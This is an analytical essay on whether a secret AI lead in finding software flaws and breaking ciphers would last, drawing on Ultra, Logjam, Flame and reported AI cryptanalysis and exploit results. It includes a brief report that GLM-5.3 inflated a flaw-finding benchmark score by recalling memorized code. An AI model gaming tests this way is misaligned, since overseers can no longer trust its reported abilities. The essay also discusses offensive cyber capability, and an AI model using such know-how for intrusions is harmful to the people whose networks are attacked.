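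Many servers used the same few primes. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) worked out the consequences in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the paper that announced the Logjam attack. For a 512-bit prime, they did the long calculation in about a week and could then break each exchange in about a minute. For a 1024-bit prime, they estimated that the long calculation would take 45 million core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year) and that each exchange would then take about 30 core-days. They thought a state could build special hardware for hundreds of millions of dollars and finish one prime in a year. It could then decrypt connections to 18% of the most popular secure websites. Finishing a second prime would let it decrypt connections to 66% of VPN servers, which encrypt links between offices or remote workers.

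No outsider has shown that a state did this. Adrian and colleagues found that leaked NSA documents were consistent with it, but the agency could have got the same results by stealing keys from routers.

If a state did make the calculation, it would have had a capability much like Ultra. It could have eavesdropped without touching either computer, and its access would not have shrunk if a second state had paid for the same calculation. But it would have had to choose its targets, since 10,000 cores could break only about 333 exchanges a day, whereas Bletchley could use one solved key to read a whole network's traffic for a day.

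Other people's discoveries would also have been unlikely to expose the secret, because the mathematics was already public and the only hidden fact would have been that somebody had paid for the computing. Victims could have protected themselves by moving to longer primes, but each owner had to change its own servers, and old equipment often could not use longer ones. After the paper appeared, browser makers rejected very short primes, which stopped attackers from tricking a connection into using a 512-bit prime but did not protect connections that used 1024-bit primes.

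### Which differences follow the technology?

| Case | Repair | Could the victim see it? | If someone else found it | Did use give it away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | The attacker supplied the replacements | Only by analysing the machine | Engineers could repair machines | It raised suspicion but gave no proof |
| Juniper | A patch | In the code, but not in the traffic | A new owner could lock out the old one | Not as far as anyone knows |
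| Flame | An emergency update within days | Yes, once someone found the program | Outsiders had a similar attack | Yes |
| 1024-bit Diffie–Hellman | Each owner had to change its own systems | No | Several states could read the same traffic | No confirmed use |

Flame used a cryptanalytic advance, but its operators lost it the way hackers lose an exploit. The intruder at Juniper tampered with software and could then listen as quietly as the codebreakers at Bletchley Park. What the victim can see therefore depends on whether the attacker has to send or change something, which both codebreakers and hackers sometimes have to do.

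The speed of repair depends largely on who controls the replacement. Microsoft could make the repair on its own within a week, while each user of a shared prime had to replace it separately. Crypto AG's customers relied on the attacker for repairs. An AI lead in finding software flaws would last longest where a single change lets the holder eavesdrop, or where the victim depends on the holder for repairs. Most flaws in ordinary software offer neither advantage.

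### What Mythos did to HAWK and AES

AI may also bring back codebreaking itself. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described what Mythos Preview found when researchers had it search for weaknesses in the mathematics of ciphers instead of in the programs that use them.

| Scheme | Version attacked | Full version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | HAWK-256, a small test version | HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 | Recovers the signing key |
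| AES-128 | 7 rounds | 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, still impractical |
| LEA | 13 rounds | 24 rounds | Recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 rounds | 32 rounds | Recovers the key with practical effort |

None of these attacks affects a system in use. A round is one pass of the scrambling procedure, and cryptographers often study versions of a cipher with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has.

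HAWK is a signature scheme, which proves who sent a message but doesn't hide its contents. Its designers had entered it in NIST's competition for schemes that would resist quantum computers, future machines that could break much of today's encryption. Mythos found an overlooked symmetry in the lattice, or mathematical grid, behind the scheme. This cut the expected number of steps needed to break HAWK-256 from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction of about 67 million times. The attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions also lost security but remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but it would remove much of HAWK's appeal, which was efficiency. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore's (2026) post for the security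 company Entrust.

The AES attack needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice under one key. A billion machines, each encrypting a billion messages a second, would take about 1.3 million years to do this. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls this result a modest improvement on work from 2013 but describes the HAWK result as "very meaningful". He expects ciphers like AES to hold up well because their designers deliberately make them messy. Public-key schemes need tidy mathematical structures, and too few people have studied those structures to rule out better attacks.

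Mythos spent about 60 hours on HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review, and the researcher guiding it was not a specialist in lattices. A secret project might therefore not need specialists. It could also check its most useful results without consulting anyone, because a program that recovers keys shows that the attack works. Anthropic had much more trouble checking the AES result, which no one can run. Two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was right.

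But making attacks easier to find helps rivals too. The blog post *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with a different mathematical approach. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering, Mythos's attack combined well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics, so another strong model could reach a similar result.

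In a more striking coincidence in October, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about how quickly any computer can solve certain logic puzzles. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the proofs were nearly identical and that both firms dated theirs to 16 October. Anthropic announced its proof hours after OpenAI, and no human had yet checked either in full. Rivals are likely to try a famous problem like this one at the same time, while a weakness in an obscure cipher might go unnoticed for longer. Still, there may have been no lead at all in this case, whereas GCHQ's lead in public-key encryption lasted for years.

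### Discoveries about encryption in use

By the end of 2026, AI research had begun to produce results about encryption that people use. On 30 November, Anthropic published a way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices, the mathematics behind two NIST standards, ML-KEM for setting up secret keys and ML-DSA for signing messages. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of outside cryptographers, had seen the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than known attacks need. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. The result matters because security would grow more slowly than expected if designers enlarged the schemes in a certain way. CIRG expects others to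 improve the attack.

Two days later, American agencies including the NSA said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the systems and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

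Outsiders can't yet judge how serious this is. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but urged organisations to move to them faster.

The companies told the government privately, so the NSA now knows of weaknesses that most of the world can't identify. But the NSA has told American agencies and contractors to replace vulnerable systems, which warns everyone else that something may be wrong. Britain could strengthen Typex without Germany noticing, but a modern government that wants thousands of suppliers to drop a cipher has to tell them, and its rivals will read the same instructions.

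Even a few outsiders may be enough to start rumours. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of speculation before Anthropic published its lattice results, including false claims that AI had broken RSA. One cryptographer had posted that he had seen a "very significant" result.

### If AI broke a cipher in use

An attacker with a practical break of the full AES or of ML-KEM could read intercepted messages without sending anything to the victim, and could use cover stories, as with Ultra, to hide how it used the information. A break of a signature scheme such as ML-DSA would be less like Ultra, because the attacker would have to send forged messages or updates, as Flame's makers did, and could get caught.

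Repair would often be slow, partly because some equipment needs new hardware. President Trump's order of June 2026 gives American agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, though their most important systems have until 2030 for setting up keys and 2031 for signatures. The web can move faster. Martin reports that ML-KEM, a post-quantum method, already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries data for many websites. Browsers typically combine ML-KEM with an older method, so an eavesdropper would have to break both.

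New encryption also can't protect messages somebody has already recorded. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. A state that secretly broke a cipher in 2028 could read messages it had intercepted in 2026, and could keep decrypting its archive after every user had switched ciphers. A software exploit can reach old documents only if they are still on a machine the attacker can get into.

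The holder's own country would probably use the broken cipher too, just as it uses Linux. If a rival's model found the same attack and the rival kept quiet, each side could keep reading the other's messages without knowing that the other had the attack too.

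## Can a hidden lead in finding flaws outlast the flaws themselves?

An agency that can rerun its model to replace a lost flaw within days may not care how briefly each flaw lasts. This is the best argument against the view that an AI lead in hacking must be short.

When a fourth Enigma rotor stopped Bletchley Park from reading German submarines' Atlantic messages, the codebreakers needed ten months and a captured codebook to read them again. Britain could not adequately replace that access by breaking another cipher, because the submarines received their orders in Enigma.

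### New flaws in, old flaws out

A small model shows when replacement is enough. Suppose the holder finds *F* new flaws a month and loses a fraction λ of its stock each month, whether to patches, to other finders or to victims who notice an attack. A month later, a stock of *N* flaws has become

*N*′ = (1 − λ)*N* + *F*

It stops changing when the holder loses as many flaws as it finds. Then λ*N* = *F*, and the steady stock is

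*N* = *F*/λ

The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates. In both columns the holder finds 100 flaws a month.

| | 5% lost each month | 50% lost each month |
|---|---|---|
| Steady stock | 100/0.05 = 2,000 | 100/0.5 = 200 |
| Average life of a flaw | 20 months | 2 months |
| Time to build half the stock from nothing | about 14 months | 1 month |
| Left three months after the search stops | about 1,715 | 25 |
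| Left a year after the search stops | about 1,080 | practically none |

Even 5% a month is harsh by older standards. The 13.5% a year implied by RAND's data is only about 1.2% a month.

A holder that loses half its known flaws every month still has 200 at any time, as long as it keeps searching. Faster repair makes the holder depend on the model instead of its stockpile, but doesn't end this kind of lead by itself.

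A stock of 200 flaws can still be too small for a particular job. If one flaw in 100 works against a certain ministry's systems, the holder has two suitable flaws on average and about a 13% chance of having none. With 2,000 flaws, it would have 20 suitable ones on average and would almost certainly have at least one.

The holder may not be able to keep finding 100 flaws a month either. It will find fewer each month as it works through a program, unless the program's flaws are dense or its developers keep adding new ones. Somebody also has to turn each flaw into a working exploit and test it against the target's version of the software, so the supply of usable exploits may grow more slowly than the number of flaws.

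### When a rival catches up

Now suppose a rival gets a similar model and finds a fraction *r* of the holder's flaws. Only the rest are exclusive, and their number is

(1 − *r*)*F*/λ

| Overlap *r* | Exclusive flaws at 5% loss | Exclusive flaws at 50% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 31% | 1,380 | 138 |
| 70% | 600 | 60 |
| 83% | about 333 | about 33 |

The middle two overlaps come from tests in which testers told small models where to look. One is the score of a typical small model on C code, and the other is the score of the best small model overall. The last overlap comes from one security firm, which reported that other models also found five-sixths of Mythos 5.2's confirmed bugs.

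If the holder runs the model again next month and finds 100 more flaws, the rival will find the same share of those too, so the overlap doesn't shrink. The holder can regain its exclusive position only with a better model or a better way of using the one it has. The ability to find flaws can therefore remain useful after any number of patches, but the lead it gives may not last long once a competent rival has a similar ability.

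### How far behind are the followers?

Outsiders can't measure how far ahead a secret model is. The nearest evidence is how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, take to match the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its estimate from the previous October as about three months.

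The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. In the first test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a program does without its source code. The second test was a set of attacks on simulated networks, including the 32-step corporate attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete.

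In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch's index method to hacking and found that GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, led the open-weight models.

| Measured by | Model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models | General ability | 4 on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
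| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network attack | More than 7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 |

AISI's summary puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That range leaves out DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the network attack, where it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking when it was released. The gap may have narrowed during 2026, but the October figure comes from a different method, so it can't show whether the gap is still narrowing.

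All these figures have limits that matter for a hidden lead. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Its test networks had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

Public tests may make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests of general ability and finds that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. The private tests may exaggerate the lag, though, because some testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which can degrade the models' performance.

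These comparisons also count from when a developer releases its model, not from when it first has one that works, so they leave out months in which a secret holder could already have been using its model. Followers can learn what is possible from a leader's announcement, and some can train their own model on a public model's answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason why another Chinese model was weak at exploits. Followers can't copy answers from a model they can't use, so they might take longer than four to seven months to match a secret one.

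Comparison with other closed models shortens the estimated lead instead. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's network attacks. AISI dates both models' results to April, so OpenAI was only weeks behind Anthropic. Days before Anthropic announced Mythos, Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, advised American agencies to get access to every domestic company's models, because the best one for hacking might come from a different firm a month later. A rival state's secret model could be similarly close, and no public test would include it.

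### What a lead of a few months is worth

The stock model can turn a lag into a number of flaws. Suppose the holder keeps improving its model, so that each month's 100 new flaws are ones its older versions would have missed. The rival is always *L* months behind and finds everything the holder found *L* months ago. Each flaw then stays exclusive for *L* months at most, and the exclusive stock is

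*F*[1 − (1 − λ)^*L*]/λ

| Rival's lag | 5% lost each month | 50% lost each month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 371 | 188 |
| 7 months | 603 | 198 |
| 24 months | 1,416 | 200 |
| No rival | 2,000 | 200 |

A long lead is hardly better than a short one if flaws disappear quickly anyway, because most are gone before the rival finds them. If flaws last, a holder with a four-month lead has less than a fifth of the flaws it would have without a rival.

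Assuming that the rival finds every flaw understates the holder's advantage. Assuming that every new flaw was beyond last month's model overstates it far more than is reasonable, since a better model also finds easy flaws that its predecessor happened to miss. Still, the table shows how a lead of a few months could last for years if the holder keeps improving fast enough to stay four months ahead. Britain's lead over the German cipher staff did not require anything like this rate of improvement, although Bletchley did have to respond to each German change.

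### Finding flaws and building exploits

Whether Mythos had a real lead depends on the skill one measures. Cheaper models seem to match much of its ability to find flaws. The policy group Aspen Digital reported in an August overview that Niels Provos, who wrote the OpenBSD code with the 27-year-old flaw, reproduced some of Mythos's findings with Anthropic's older public models. He used a harness, software that gives a model tools and memory and organises its work. The security company XBOW said that GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out half a year earlier.

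GLM-5.3 followed in August. Its developer, Z.ai, said it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%.

That score may partly reflect memorized code. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and tested whether GLM-5.3 could find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what was changed, but this helps little in finding a flaw that was always there. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem weakens the test as a measure of flaw-finding more than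 it weakens the comparison between open and closed models.

Those who think Mythos was special reply that its lead was in developing exploits, and Z.ai's own figures support them. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. British and American government testers found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels of the same benchmark.

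But GLM-5.3 came much closer to the original Mythos. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference could easily be chance. In a second, internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in only 4% of 100 tasks, but GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had done so in none.

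*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the work, was written five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It concludes that models with Mythos-like skill at building exploits "have now arrived". Anthropic has an interest in warning about open-weight models, which compete with its own, but it gains nothing by understating how far ahead Mythos was. By these tests, Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits over any model the public could download lasted about as long as AISI's figures would suggest, though Mythos 5 was still ahead.

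Irregular's results are less favourable to GLM-5.3. The model completed only three of 13 simulated attacks, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

Cheap exploit-building also lets small groups do work that used to require experts. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent versions of Firefox. The model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet sent to users, and a typical exploit cost about $1,000 in computing. In a similar test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code. The tests used different patches, so they don't show which model is better.

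### A known model with secret uses

Since April 2026, every intelligence service in the world has known roughly what Mythos Preview can do, because Anthropic announced the model and AISI published its test results. But they do not know who has used it for hacking, or against whom.

The best-known report of such use concerns the NSA. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, the Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to guide its use of the model and adapt the model to particular tasks. Someone close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The newspaper could not establish whether the agency had used Mythos in live operations or Anthropic's staff had helped with any. The NSA neither confirmed nor denied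 the story, and Anthropic did not comment.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* gives much the same account, but it relies on the same newspaper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

If the report is right, the model is known and only the NSA's uses of it are secret. China can therefore read the model's test results, search its own software for flaws with the best model it has, and watch its networks more closely, all without first catching the NSA.

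The NSA may still have a hidden lead in the narrower sense that a rival would know the lead existed but not how large it was. An adapted version could be much better than the one AISI tested, and Provos's results suggest how much a harness can add to an ordinary model. If so, a rival that judged the danger from published scores would underestimate it.

It would be harder to keep a model completely secret. A company has to tell customers about a product to sell it, so a government would have to forbid the announcement or train the model itself. Either would involve many engineers and a lot of computing equipment. The June story came from people who knew about a group of only six or so.

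Rivals could also guess that someone has a hidden lead. If hacking skill comes with general progress in coding, as Anthropic says it did for Mythos, an intelligence service that sees public coding models improve quickly has reason to suspect that somebody's unreleased model is already good at finding flaws. Even if it guessed wrong about who had one, it would have a reason to search its own software. The Germans had no comparable warning that Enigma was broken, since no public machine was getting visibly better at solving ciphers.

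A secret model can also be stolen. A spy who copied its parameters would have most of the capability at once, and the holder might not notice the theft. A German spy at Bletchley could have revealed that Enigma was broken, but he could not have taken the bombes or the thousands of people who worked there.

### What happens to flaws that spies already hold?

Public AI models also threaten secrets unrelated to AI. In *Anthropic Mythos*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank argues that governments had kept flaws in important software secret for years, and that models like Mythos will now find them. Companies will patch the flaws, and intelligence agencies will lose sources that no one was targeting. Blank expects every agency to rush to find replacements, probably with its own AI.

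The stock model shows how large such a loss could be. If an agency's staff find two flaws a month by hand and lose 1.2% of their stock a month, close to RAND's rate, their stock levels off at about 167 flaws.

| Monthly loss | Steady stock at two finds a month | Finds a month needed to keep 167 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | about 167 | 2 |
| 5% | 40 | about 8 |
| 50% | 4 | about 83 |

The same staff can maintain a stock of only four flaws if half disappear every month. To maintain 167, they would have to find flaws more than 40 times as fast, which is possible only with a strong model. AI-aided repair therefore makes an old stock of flaws much less valuable and the ability to find new ones much more so. A country with a large stock and no model would lose the most.

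Blank goes further and says that some of the flaws Mythos found were tools that states had developed over decades. He gives no evidence, and it would be hard to get, because an agency that lost a flaw would not say so. Routine patches already remove some flaws that agencies hold, which is enough to support the weaker claim that wide searches will too.

He also warns that a defence adequate today will be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two. These figures assume a doubling every four months. Models may well be improving at about that rate on tests, but a model that can complete tasks twice as long does not necessarily get into twice as many networks.

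Blank expects the largest companies to repair their software while water utilities, small hospitals and school districts remain unpatched for years. An agency's old flaws would then survive longest in systems that few foreign ministries use. If the NSA does use Mythos, the model may be helping the agency find new flaws while also helping Anthropic's repair programme eliminate some of the agency's old ones.

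### When would a holder keep quiet?

A state may not want to hide such a lead forever, because the lead can't frighten a rival that doesn't know about it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) discuss what they call clandestine capabilities. While a new tank still works if the enemy hears about it, a method that depends on an enemy's mistake may become useless, because the enemy can correct the mistake.

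*Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long (2020), uses two variables to predict whether a state will conceal or reveal a capability in a long peacetime rivalry. The first is the capability's uniqueness, meaning how hard it would be for the state to do the same job another way. The second is how well the rival could respond if it knew about the capability.

| | Rival could respond easily | Rival would respond slowly or badly |
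|---|---|---|
| Holder has no substitute | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| Holder has substitutes | Depends on the case | Reveal |

CANOPY WING is their example of the first kind. According to East German intelligence, it was an early-1980s American programme to disrupt Soviet military communications. The Americans kept it secret because nothing else could do the same job and the Soviets could fairly easily have removed the weaknesses it relied on. In 1983, by contrast, the United States published intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces would have found it slow and expensive to change their radio procedures.

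For AI, the theory has different implications for a flaw and for the ability to find flaws. The holder should hide a flaw that offers the only way into a power station's control system, because it is unique and easy to fix, but could use up one of several hundred browser flaws to make a point, because it is replaceable.

Hiding the capability is most worthwhile while nobody else has it, and protects much less once rivals have models only a few months behind. A rival with a good model could start searching its own software the day it learned of the capability, but owners would still have to install the fixes. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to deal fully with flaws on an American government list of those already under attack has risen from 32 days to 43. If organisations are that slow when they know a flaw is under attack, the holder of the capability might decide that it could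 reveal a good deal and still break into their systems.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a capability is the ability to do something, not the tool that does it. A state can show that it can hit ships at a certain distance without revealing how the missile works. AI makes this kind of demonstration fairly easy, because the holder of a lead could report 50 serious flaws to the software's makers and let everyone see the repairs. In the example with 2,000 flaws, it would find another 50 in half a month.

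The holder would lose more flaws if the demonstration alarmed the rival. Suppose the rival searched harder and the holder's monthly losses rose from 5% to 10%. Its steady stock would fall from 2,000 to 1,000, a far greater loss than the 50 it gave away. Anthropic willingly accepted this kind of loss in April because it wanted people to search for flaws and repair them. Green and Long's theory is about states competing for advantage and explains little about a company with that aim.

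In an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long said that a state in a major war would use what it had in order to win. This fits Ultra badly, because Britain used Ultra throughout a major war and still concealed it. Britain could do both because reading a message did not use anything up. Long was describing weapons that may work only once, which are more like exploits than broken ciphers.

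Long's main case is American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, the United States could follow them and kept this secret, because it had few other sources of warning of a major war and expected the Soviets to build quieter submarines if they found out. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, told the Soviets, who developed longer-range missiles and kept their submarines near home, where Soviet forces could protect them. By the 1980s, the Americans had regained much of their tracking ability and spoke about it openly, because they thought the Soviets would find it very hard to make their submarines quiet enough to avoid it.

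The capability survived the loss of its secret but took years to rebuild. The Americans were also slow to understand what had happened, even though the Soviets had changed where their submarines sailed. A rival that learned of a secret AI model could search and patch its own networks without any visible change, and the model's holder might attribute its failed attacks to ordinary maintenance.
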